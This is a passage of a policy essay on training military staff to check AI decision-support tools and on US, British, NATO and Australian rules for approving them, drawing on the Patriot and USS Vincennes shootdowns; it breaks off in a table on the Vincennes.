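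The U.S. Marine Corps' basic AI course emphasises awareness over technical expertise, according to the order that introduced it, *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026). It covers basic concepts, practical uses and ways AI can support decisions. A spokesman told Task & Purpose (2026) that it also includes interviews with Marine specialists about policy and operational use. For the practical part, Marines use GenAI.mil on a government computer or a commercial chatbot on their own device.

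Marines who complete the course should have "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools", which, according to the order, should speed up operations. This goal concerns willingness to use the tools, so a Marine could meet it without being able to spot a fuel figure that a tool had invented. The course is the first step in a wider programme that also aims for proficiency and ethical use. Intermediate and advanced courses are due in the 2027 fiscal year and may teach more about checking AI output.

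The Marine Corps records completion in each Marine's training file. Semper Admin Portal's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)*, a plain-language guide, says this tracking is "for compliance, not credit". Neither the guide nor the order mentions a test. A commander can therefore see who finished the course, but not who learned to recognise bad output.

A short test would be easy to add to the course. If 10,000 Marines each judged four wrong statements from a chatbot, mixed with right ones, the Marine Corps would have 40,000 judgements of wrong output. Four per person are far too few to grade anyone, but together they would show which errors Marines tend to miss. The Corps could also test a random half of the Marines before the course and the other half afterwards, to find out whether the 45-minute course had any effect on how well they check output.

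### GenAI.mil: the order to use it and the offer of training

The Pentagon told its staff to use GenAI.mil before many of them had any training on it. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the memo of 9 December 2025, which instructed personnel to log in, learn the platform and make it part of their daily work immediately. On the same day, the War Department (2025) promised all employees free training, in sessions meant to "build confidence in using AI" and teach staff to use it to its full potential.

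Users gave a different account in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published a little over a week later. They said the Pentagon had not yet released formal training or a comprehensive guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. One senior Army official said that when a pop-up announced the platform, people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers.

Both accounts may be accurate, since a department can promise training before it is ready, or offer sessions most employees have not heard about. DefenseScoop interviewed only a handful of people, most of them anonymously, which is too few to show how common their experience was. But the complaint persisted. In February, when the portal had 1.1 million users, DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* noted that users and experts had criticised an apparent lack of rigorous training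 and evaluation before the order to use the portal.

Poor guidance can lead staff to rely on AI too little or too much. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit told DefenseScoop that he would not use the platform until someone explained how to use it and in which workflows. Another official worried that the model's use of stored web content could degrade its answers. Users could turn this off, but the official thought the average user would not understand the risk or know to look for the setting. A short lesson on approved uses and that setting could have helped with both problems.

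The available training has since grown. In January, the Marine Corps directed users to self-help material on the portal. By September, according to Lopez, employees could take free live or on-demand training for each of the portal's tools. Separate training for each tool makes sense because the models may fail in different ways.

Participation in training is harder to establish. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that 50,000 people had signed up for training by June, with a waiting list remaining. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cited these figures as evidence that people want to learn, but he did not say how many had finished the training. There was one sign-up for every 30 GenAI.mil users.

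Harper (2026) reported in September that about half a million people were using GenAI.mil almost daily. Even if all 50,000 people who had signed up for the training by June had finished it and were near-daily users, nine in ten near-daily users would still not have had it. The real share of untrained users may be lower, because more people could have signed up over the summer and others may have used the self-help material. The waiting list suggests that, at least in June, the training lacked places rather than interest.

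### Confidence and checking

Michael compared the rules for GenAI.mil with those for a web browser, saying that staff can misuse either, that policies forbid it, and that "it's not that different". The comparison is reasonable for rules about what people may search for or upload, but it has little bearing on whether an answer is right. An officer who follows every rule about sensitive data can still rely on a wrong answer and send tanks over a weak bridge.

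Official messages about accuracy also conflict. In its launch release, the War Department said the first model's use of Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable" and greatly reduce fabrication. Six weeks later, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) warned that such tools may produce inaccurate, biased or incomplete information. It made users responsible for verifying any output before official use and accountable for the resulting product.

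The Marine warning is the better guide, but it includes no method for verifying an output. Making people accountable may also change little by itself. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly affect their performance. A practical instruction, such as to open the source for every figure that affects the plan, would be more useful.

The launch release also described the tools as secure for operational use because they are certified for sensitive unclassified information. The certification covers data protection, but a new user could easily think it also covers the quality of the answers, so a first lesson ought to explain the difference.

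Verification need not take up all the time that AI saves. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take 200 staff hours by hand and five with AI. If the report contained 300 factual statements and each took three minutes to check, verification would add 15 hours, so a headquarters that allowed only five hours would leave its staff no time to check. With verification, the report would take 20 hours, still a tenth of the original time.

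Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, described training mainly as a way to get more staff using AI. He said at a MeriTalk event in July that some Marines were very hesitant and that training was "really the key" to adoption. He wanted staff to feel comfortable with the technology, understand how it works and see how it could help with their own jobs.

His approach suits a Marine who is nervous about drafting a routine memo, where a mistake is easy to correct. It is less suitable for one who has good reason to hesitate because the last draft gave the wrong unit strength.

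The difference will matter more as the portal spreads to other networks. In June, Michael stressed that he was talking about average employees rather than combat staff. Harper reports that by September another Pentagon official was planning to put the newest commercial models on secret and top-secret networks. An intelligence section may soon have the same kind of chatbot alongside its classified reports, and lessons built around job descriptions will not have prepared its staff to use it there.

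### Training inside the headquarters

The Marine Corps introduced Maven in selected units first. Terrill reports that dozens of units received access and training in August 2025, and that about 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before a later training summit. Every command can now use Maven, although the Corps has not yet published the implementation plan it intends to issue. The Corps offers training materials on a secure website and encourages each command to name an implementation lead.

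The lead could be the most useful part of this arrangement, depending on what commanders ask the lead to do. A lead judged by the number of new accounts will mostly persuade people to log in, but one who also records the errors staff find could supply examples for the next training session.

US Army Pacific has made AI instruction part of its staff routine. Every commander's update begins with a "data minute". According to Siegel, participants use it to examine ways to use generative AI or agents. General Ronald Clark, who commands the force, described the practice. Siegel presents it as an attempt to speed up the adoption of AI while keeping human judgement in charge, but does not say how long it lasts or report any assessment or results.

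Frequent short sessions can keep up with changes in the tools better than a single course can, and they reach the commander as well as the staff. However, people tend to bring successes to a meeting with a general. On some mornings the staff could instead show an output that somebody found to be wrong and how they found it, an odd-looking answer that proved right, or a vehicle that no tool flagged. If the commander thanks the officer who made a correction, it also becomes easier for other officers to object.

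The table compares the four programmes. "Not mentioned" means the item does not appear in the orders, releases and press reports described here, though an instructor may still teach it.

| | GenAI.mil sessions | Marine basic course | Marine Maven training | Army Pacific "data minute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any department employee | All Marines; civilians encouraged | Units with access | Participants in the commander's update |
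| Compulsory | Offered free | Yes, once | Not mentioned | Part of every update |
| Length | Not mentioned | About 45 minutes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Operating the tool | Yes, for each tool | Practical exercise | Yes | Examples of use |
| How the tool fails | Not mentioned | "Risk-informed" use, no details | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Practice with errors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
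| Verification | Not mentioned | Separate order requires it for GenAI.mil | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Assessment | Not mentioned | Completion recorded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Most of the subjects missing from the training announcements are those with the best experimental support, above all practice with errors. The lessons may still cover them, because an announcement meant to attract users has little reason to discuss failures. Publishing a syllabus and a few sample questions would show what the lessons cover without revealing anything about operations.

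### What each role needs to be able to do

Riflemen and targeting officers take the same Marine course, which is reasonable for an introduction, but their later training should differ because they can make different mistakes. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted an AI education strategy based on the same general principle, grouping the workforce by what people do with AI. The competences below are suggestions drawn from the errors and experiments already described, not from an official syllabus.

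Commanders should be able to work out whether their staff can carry out the checks they have ordered, because otherwise they will probably end up shortening the checks without realizing it. Suppose a commander wants 240 targets reviewed in a 12-hour shift, at 20 minutes each, and has four reviewers. Each can check 36 targets, so together they can check 144. The commander can assign three more reviewers, accept fewer targets, or shorten the check and take responsibility for doing so.

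Planners rarely have time to verify everything in a draft, so they need to find the assumption that would do the most damage if it were wrong. An instructor could give them a plan with 20 assumptions, one of them false and fatal to the plan, and let them check only three. Planners who chose at random would find the false one 15 per cent of the time, so a group that does much better has learned which assumptions to check.

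Intelligence analysts must be able to find what the software missed. Task & Purpose describes an experiment in which Marines evaded an AI security camera by somersaulting, hiding under a cardboard box or using a tree as cover. A film of such a test would make a memorable lesson about omission errors. Checking unflagged images at random is a poor remedy. If five of 1,000 unflagged images contain a vehicle, an analyst who opens 50 at random has only about a 23 per cent chance of seeing any of them. The analyst has to use other information, such as a patrol's report of bulldozers at a ford, to decide which images to open.

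Legal advisers need to recognise when one source is based on another. A targeting file may cite both a database entry and an AI summary, but if the summary draws on the entry, their agreement adds no further evidence. The adviser should be able to ask where each piece of evidence came from and how old it is, and to withhold approval if nobody knows.

Lawyers also help make it possible for staff to override an AI system. Siegel cites Eric Jensen, a former special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel, who says people may hesitate to override an automated system. Jensen also asks when someone should be held accountable for an intervention that turns out to be unfounded. Staff need a clear answer before a crisis, because training on automation bias will not remove the fear of being blamed for stopping a valid strike.

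Technical staff should be able to tell whether a tool still works for their headquarters' tasks after its model or data has changed. They could keep 100 questions with known answers and run them after every update. A drop from 95 correct answers to 75 would show that the tool had got worse, though a drop to 90 could be chance. They also need to compare a model's training data with the conditions in which it will be used. Siegel describes a drone-recognition project that used 100,000 synthetic images and 77,077 pictures of a miniature Reaper drone. A technical officer should ask how well the resulting model recognizes a full-sized drone in rain.

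The U.S. Marine Corps' *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Programs* (2026) invited nominations in March for a fellowship at the Naval Postgraduate School, where some Marines can study AI in more depth. But specialists are no longer the only people who build AI tools. Department staff have used GenAI.mil to create more than 100,000 agents, according to DefenseScoop. If a logistics sergeant makes an agent to summarise fuel reports, someone should test it before the rest of the section relies on it.

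### Learning to do the work unaided

Some people DefenseScoop interviewed in December feared that troops would no longer learn to communicate or complete routine tasks by themselves. An officer who starts using AI early in their career might never develop the judgement needed to check it.

Two of the interviews show why the worry is plausible. A reservist who had used the portal to help write 60-day training plans found the results acceptable, but he noticed some generic filler and, because he knew the proper doctrinal terms, saw that they were missing. An infantry corporal used the portal to write standing procedures for his company, and it covered points he had not considered. His superiors praised the result, and he warned that users must check the facts. Still, someone who would not have thought of those points may also fail to notice when the next draft leaves one out.

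These are anecdotes about what people noticed, and they do not measure any loss of skill. The corporal's company may also have got better procedures than it would have had without the tool.

A lack of skill could do more harm than the missed errors alone. The careful officer in the earlier example corrected 60 per cent of the tool's errors and raised the number of right answers in 1,000 from 900 to 915. If a second officer, who never learned the job, objects to correct outputs just as often but corrects only 10 per cent of the errors, the number falls to 865. The second officer has followed the order to check, but the result is worse than if they had accepted every output. That officer is also of little help when enemy jamming cuts the headquarters off from the tool.

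The usual reply is that training can require unaided work first. Student officers would write an estimate by hand, and an instructor would correct it before they could use a chatbot. Chiang and Yin's experiment gives this some support, because its short lessons about a model's limits mainly helped people who were already fairly good at the task.

But unaided practice does not guarantee careful checking later. The students in the first Berlin experiment had practised finding faults by hand, and many still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. So once students can do the task alone, a course should also have them use the tool on cases that include planted errors.

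The order of these stages probably matters less for an experienced officer than for a new one, but experienced officers can get out of practice because daily use of AI leaves them few occasions to work without it. To stay in practice, a section could write its own estimate once a month before anyone opens the tool's version, then compare the two. The comparison would test the tool as well as the staff. If the staff's estimates kept missing things that the tool found, the section would have good reason to rely on the tool more.

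Practice without AI takes time, and not every skill is worth it. Many people use GenAI.mil for award packages and emails, and an officer who becomes slower at writing these without it has lost little that a headquarters needs in war. But estimating how much fuel a tank company burns across wet fields is worth the time, because an officer without a rough idea of the answer has no reason to suspect an AI tool's mistake.

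## National and alliance rules on military decision-support tools

A section chief can decide how often the staff works without its tools, but someone higher up decides whether the headquarters may use a tool. A framework for that decision must specify which tools it covers, who approves a use, what evidence the approver must see, who needs training, and what happens after a failure. These choices depend on one another. For example, an approver who never hears about failures has no reason to withdraw an approval.

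The rules also differ in how binding they are. Treaties, such as those on the law of war, and national statutes are binding law, which no defence minister can waive. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether an analyst or a program proposed it, but it sets no standard for the program itself. Internal orders bind a ministry's staff, and the ministry can change them without legislative approval. Voluntary commitments are promises between governments that no court enforces. Most of the rules that deal directly with decision-support tools are internal orders or voluntary commitments.

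### American policy before 2026

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require its use to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply both in and outside combat, so they cover tools that only give advice. Under the reliability principle, the most concrete of the five, a tool should have well-defined uses and the department should test it for those uses. Software tested on road marches would therefore need new tests before staff used it to plan a river crossing. The governability principle includes the ability to switch off a tool that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not specify who must approve a tool or what standard it must meet in testing.

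A June 2022 plan turned the principles into tasks, including testing and staff training, and assigned them to particular offices. It named trust as the desired end state, which is a doubtful goal if the tool is poor. However, it also called for monitoring, confidence measures and user feedback, which would give operators some evidence to base their trust on.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive categorizes weapon systems mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

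Whether the directive covers a tool that only advises depends on where the tool is installed. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, includes the weapon's functions for pointing out or ranking possible targets. Ranking software built into a missile battery is therefore probably covered. The same software on a map in the intelligence section, where a person reads the list and then chooses which unit should fire, probably is not, and software that drafts courses of action is even less likely to be. An officer can follow a wrong recommendation just as easily in all three cases.

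Some analysts would move this boundary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions. The first approach would bring many more headquarters tools under the directive, but rules written for missiles might not suit fuel-planning software.

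### The memoranda of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, reviews them. The AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) matters most for decision support. In it, Hegseth launched Agent Network, whose agents are to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

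Several of his orders affect how tools reach a headquarters. Vendors must be able to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and this will be a primary criterion when the department buys models. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to include standard wording that allows "any lawful use". Vendors' own usage limits then no longer act as a safeguard, which leaves more of the judgement to the department. The chief digital office must also measure how fast tools are deployed, how much people use them and how they affect missions.

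Under the 30-day rule, a staff's AI models could change more often than the staff is trained. If a vendor released a new model every three months, a staff could change models four times a year, but the Marine Corps requires its AI course only once.

The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the department's head of research and engineering. The board may waive non-statutory requirements, which are set by the department's own rules rather than by Congress, and escalate other obstacles for a quick decision. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the possible obstacles, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. The board could therefore waive a test of a planning tool if only an internal order required it. The memo makes no exception for safety tests or user training, and does not require the board to publish its waivers.

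Breaking Defense noted that under both the old and the 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary could already skip most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The board's waiver power is broader because it covers any non-statutory requirement and the memo does not make urgent need a condition.

The department is still writing safeguards. An instruction that took effect in September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which model and version they used. The instruction covers software, not plans, but a fuel estimate for an armoured brigade could reasonably be treated the same way.

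### Which American duties still apply

Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the January memo, but he did not name the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09 for repeal, so both remained in force. An official who found a conflict between them and the memo would presumably follow the memo, so it is hard to know how much influence the principles now have.

President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that it replaced a Biden-era memorandum and describes the change as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also lists systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft mentions rigorous testing throughout and a guarantee that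 no vendor can modify a fielded system without federal approval. That guarantee could slightly slow the 30-day delivery of new models, but the delay would be useful if the approver asks for test results.

NSPM-11 calls for expanded training, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending.

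Congress can impose duties that the board cannot waive. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly defence policy law, required the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing and approving AI models. That duty is statutory, but the framework's detailed tests could be internal rules, and so open to waiver, unless the act itself sets them.

The 2027 act might go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. The text names operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change", which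 fits the reading that the present directive does not cover such tools. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final version.

| Source of duty | Force | Covers a tool that only advises? | Position in 2026 |
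|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding law | Covers the attack, not the testing of the tool | Applies; no waiver |
| Five principles, 2020 | Internal policy | Yes | Not named for repeal; must align with the January memo |
| Responsible AI plan, 2022 | Internal plan | Yes | Same |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Internal order | Probably only inside a weapon system | Update ordered in June |
| AI strategy memo, January 2026 | Internal order | Yes | Allows waivers of non-statutory requirements |
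| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Presidential order | Yes | Replaced the Biden-era memorandum |
| Authorisation act for 2026 | Statute | Yes, through the assessment of models | In force |
| Authorisation act for 2027 | Bill | Would, in the House committee's version | Not agreed by mid-November |

### Britain's JSP 936

The UK puts more of its rules in one document, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. This internal directive uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for what is only recommended. The software it covers includes tools for developing courses of action, allocating tasks and planning logistics.

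Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are out of scope when the material they produce poses little risk. If a planner used Copilot to plan a river crossing, the tool would seem to come back into scope, but no one else might notice.

Each project must assess its ethical risks at the start and again when a material change affects them. The assessment combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is, and the resulting rating determines who must approve the use.

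| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent under-secretary, a senior civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the joint requirements or investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service command or other major organisation, which may delegate |

This arrangement sends the most dangerous uses to the highest level for approval and leaves routine ones to lower levels. Its weakness is that the rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. For a planning tool, the main safeguard is often an officer who checks the output. Suppose the tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 routes. If the project team assumes that officers will catch 95 of them, leaving five, the rating might be "moderate". If officers actually catch 60, 40 errors remain, eight times as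 many as assumed, and the approval may have gone to the wrong level. The team could avoid this by measuring how many errors its officers catch before the team fills in the form.

Every major organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have suitable assurance. Assurance is documented evidence that a tool is fit for a stated use, reviewed before and during that use. The organisation's board must send the second permanent under-secretary a yearly statement on ethics, backed by auditable evidence. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check.

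JSP 936 comes unusually close to the goal of calibrated trust, describing training as critical for helping users understand a system's limits and "calibrate their trust in the system under different use cases and conditions". Training is to include unusual cases in which the team has to fall back on other ways of working. Commands must train and supervise staff until they are competent, though in 2024 the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles. The advice on analysing training needs repeats the point about trust, but it is worded as a "should" and so is not mandatory.

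Some of the most useful duties concern daily work. Anyone who uses AI to produce a document, such as a draft plan, must say so on it, which would stop a planner from presenting a chatbot's course of action as the section's own. After an update, testers must check that both the old and new functions work. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

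By contrast, when a tool advises an operator, staff "should", rather than "must", identify other sources of information and where these come from. Experts "should" also check output that supports important or risky decisions. The evidence on over-reliance suggests that both provisions are good candidates for changing to "must", at least for target lists.

The ministry described the document in 2024 as an aiming point or ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Projects that cannot comply may tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* record that the new senior officers were still working out how to find resources for the job. A year later, UK Defence Journal's *MOD Publishes Report on Responsible Military AI* reported that every major organisation had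 appointed one. The law firm Burges Salmon has since described guidance, called the AIPH, on how the ministry expects developers and users to provide evidence. The existence of the posts and guidance reveals little about how many tools the officers have examined or rejected.

### NATO and Australia

NATO members agreed six principles for using AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles are voluntary, and each member applies them through its own rules. A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps members put the principles into practice, but it does not decide which tools their forces may use. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in 2024.

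Officers in an allied headquarters remain subject to their own countries' rules on AI. Before British forces use AI developed abroad, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. In a multinational corps headquarters, a British planner might therefore need an assurance statement for a tool that an American colleague already uses. A common certificate would help both planners, provided that it listed the tasks on which the tool had passed testing and did not just declare it trustworthy.

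Australia, which is outside NATO, has a shorter framework, the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). It covers every AI technology in the department and the armed forces, from research to disposal. One identifiable Accountable Officer is accountable for a tool at each stage of its life, and staff must document the handover to the next officer. The Accountable Officer records and accepts the tool's risks and limits, chooses how people will supervise it, and ensures that users are trained in proportion to the risk.

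The emphasis on handover is valuable because knowledge of a fault can easily be lost when a tool moves from its developers to its users. An acquisition officer may know that the bridge data is a month old, while the planners who inherit the tool do not. Australia also requires testing and reviews after incidents. But the published settings contain no table like Britain's matching levels of risk to levels of approval, so two Accountable Officers might treat the same planning tool quite differently.

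The United States and Britain describe the human role in different words. The American requirement, as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, is for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British equivalent is "context-appropriate human involvement". Both wordings sensibly leave room for the facts of a case, but a commander cannot tell from either whether 20 seconds of human review is enough.

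### International commitments on automation bias

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use. The training should help them understand the AI's capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration counts decision-support systems as military AI, so the commitment covers a headquarters chatbot as well as a weapon. Training the people who approve a tool's use is wise because they set the standard of checking for everybody else.

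The declaration is voluntary. It does not specify how long training should last or how to show that it worked, so a 45-minute course could arguably satisfy it. Australia says its policy settings implement the declaration, which is how such a commitment can become an internal order. Hegseth's January memo does not mention automation bias.

States have also discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Working drafts from these talks have included similar measures, such as training operators and reducing automation bias. The group of experts was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. A draft is not law, and even if states decided to negotiate a treaty, it would bind none of them until they had agreed on a text and ratified it. The talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets, so a rule limited to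 those weapons would not cover an analyst who accepts forty labels from a decision-support tool, although the bias is the same.

### The dispute over speed

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats slow approval and testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This is a serious point, because a staff that has to wait for a good tool makes avoidable mistakes in the meantime. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Michael, the chief technology officer, adds that "speed defines victory in the AI era". His claim is a forecast about war and does not show that any particular review was a waste of time.

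The argument against skipping a review is that staff must then find the faults themselves, with less time and fewer means of doing so. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, which builds in checks that are hard to find in a model. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, wants Congress to oversee such tools but worries that controls will loosen too slowly as the tools improve.

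The two claims are compatible, and some arithmetic shows when each should prevail. Suppose a sound tool saves *v* staff hours a day. There is a chance *q* that it has a serious fault, which costs *h* hours a day until the staff notice it after *L* days. A review takes *T* days and has a chance *s* of finding the fault first. If the fault can be fixed at once, the review is worth having when:

*q* · *s* · *h* · *L* > *v* · *T*

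The left side is the expected harm that the review prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost during the review. For example, a tool might save 20 hours a day but have a 20 per cent chance of a fault that wastes 60 hours a day, and a review might find half of such faults. If staff would notice the fault themselves after 10 days, the review is worthwhile only if it takes less than 3 days. The limit rises to 18 days if they would take 60 days to notice, and to 60 days if they would take 200.

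The figures are invented, but they show that much depends on how fast users discover a fault on their own. Hegseth's approach relies on feedback from operators "within days not years", which works well when a tool crashes but badly when it is wrong in a way its users tend to miss. Many people missed such errors in the experiments on automation bias.

Updates differ because staff can keep using the old model during the review. If the new model saves only 2 more hours a day and carries the same risk of a fault, the 60-day case justifies a review of up to 180 days. On these assumptions, the 30-day rule is hardest to defend for a headquarters that already has a working model.

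### One planning tool under two frameworks

Suppose a vendor offers the corps a tool that drafts plans for river crossings, including routes, fuel and timings. It performs well in a demonstration, but its bridge data is a month old. The table shows how the British directive and the American documents would apply to this tool.

| | Britain: JSP 936 | United States: 2020 principles and January 2026 memo |
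|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Course-of-action software is a listed example | Both apply; Directive 3000.09 probably does not |
| Approver | Set by the risk rating | No scale of approvers by risk; the board can waive non-statutory steps |
| Evidence | Tests across the stated operating conditions, including edge cases, and a record of where the data came from | Tests within defined uses, plus measures of speed, use and mission effect |
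| Training | Training and supervision until staff are competent | No set standard for users |
| New model | Retest old and new functions | Deployment within 30 days of release |
| Failure | Withdrawal until review | Ability to switch the tool off |

JSP 936 requires testers to record where the bridge data came from, which gives them a good chance of seeing how old it is. They could still miss its age, because the directive requires accurate and relevant data but lets the project choose the test cases, and the tool would pass a test that used only intact bridges. The team could also set the rating too low if it assumed that planners always open the engineers' report. If the senior officer has a long queue and a small staff, the corps may wait months to learn something it could have found out with one telephone call to the vendor.

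Under the American process, the tool might arrive in weeks. A careful command could still run the same tests, because the memo does not forbid them and the principle of reliability calls for them. But if the board had waived the test, the planners would be the first people able to find the fault. Usage figures would not reveal it, because planners unaware of the fault would use the tool just as much. No real tanks cross the bridge in a staff exercise, so the error could go unnoticed through a year of apparently successful use and first appear in a war.

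For this tool, the claim that missing reviews pass risk to the staff is more convincing, but mainly because no one checked the date of the data, which takes an afternoon. Delay is a stronger argument against the rest of a long review if the corps wants the tool only for supply runs on roads that its own drivers used the day before, since they would report a closed bridge the same day.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon order of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons. Under the order, officials give interim or time-limited approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, while the longer paperwork continues, and they must give a signed explanation for any refusal. Officials could approve a planning tool in the same way, allowing its use for supply runs until a set date but not for river crossings until someone had tested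 it on a case where a bridge had closed the week before.

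## Oversight inside a headquarters

A ministry can approve a planning tool for supply runs and forbid it for river crossings, but the headquarters has to make sure that planners follow those limits even when they are tired. How a headquarters organises its people also affects how much they rely on the tool. The best-documented evidence comes from the crews of two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which track aircraft and missiles by radar and fire interceptors at them.

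### Patriot in 2003

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado had just begun its descent when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired and killed both airmen.

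The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of IFF signal that coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

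The computer had already counted the missing IFF reply among its reasons for calling the Tornado a missile, so the IFF query was not an independent check. Waiting would have been a better check, since the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

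Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any shot. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires unless somebody stops it. One launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot was killed. The safeguard depended on a director who either did not know or did not remember that the order would let the launchers fire automatically.

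### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship, which carried the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that fighter jets also used. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between first radar contact and the decision to fire.

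An operator queried the aircraft's IFF and once saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from another aircraft at the airport, because the operator had to move the query area by hand to follow the airliner. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification. The ship broadcast warnings and got no answer.

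The captain held his fire at 20 miles. Then another operator began reporting, with growing agitation, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

| | Ship's recorded data | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet | Falling rapidly |
| IFF | A code that civilian aircraft use, apart from one momentary military signal | Code of an Iranian fighter |
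| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor | Off its route and moving to attack |

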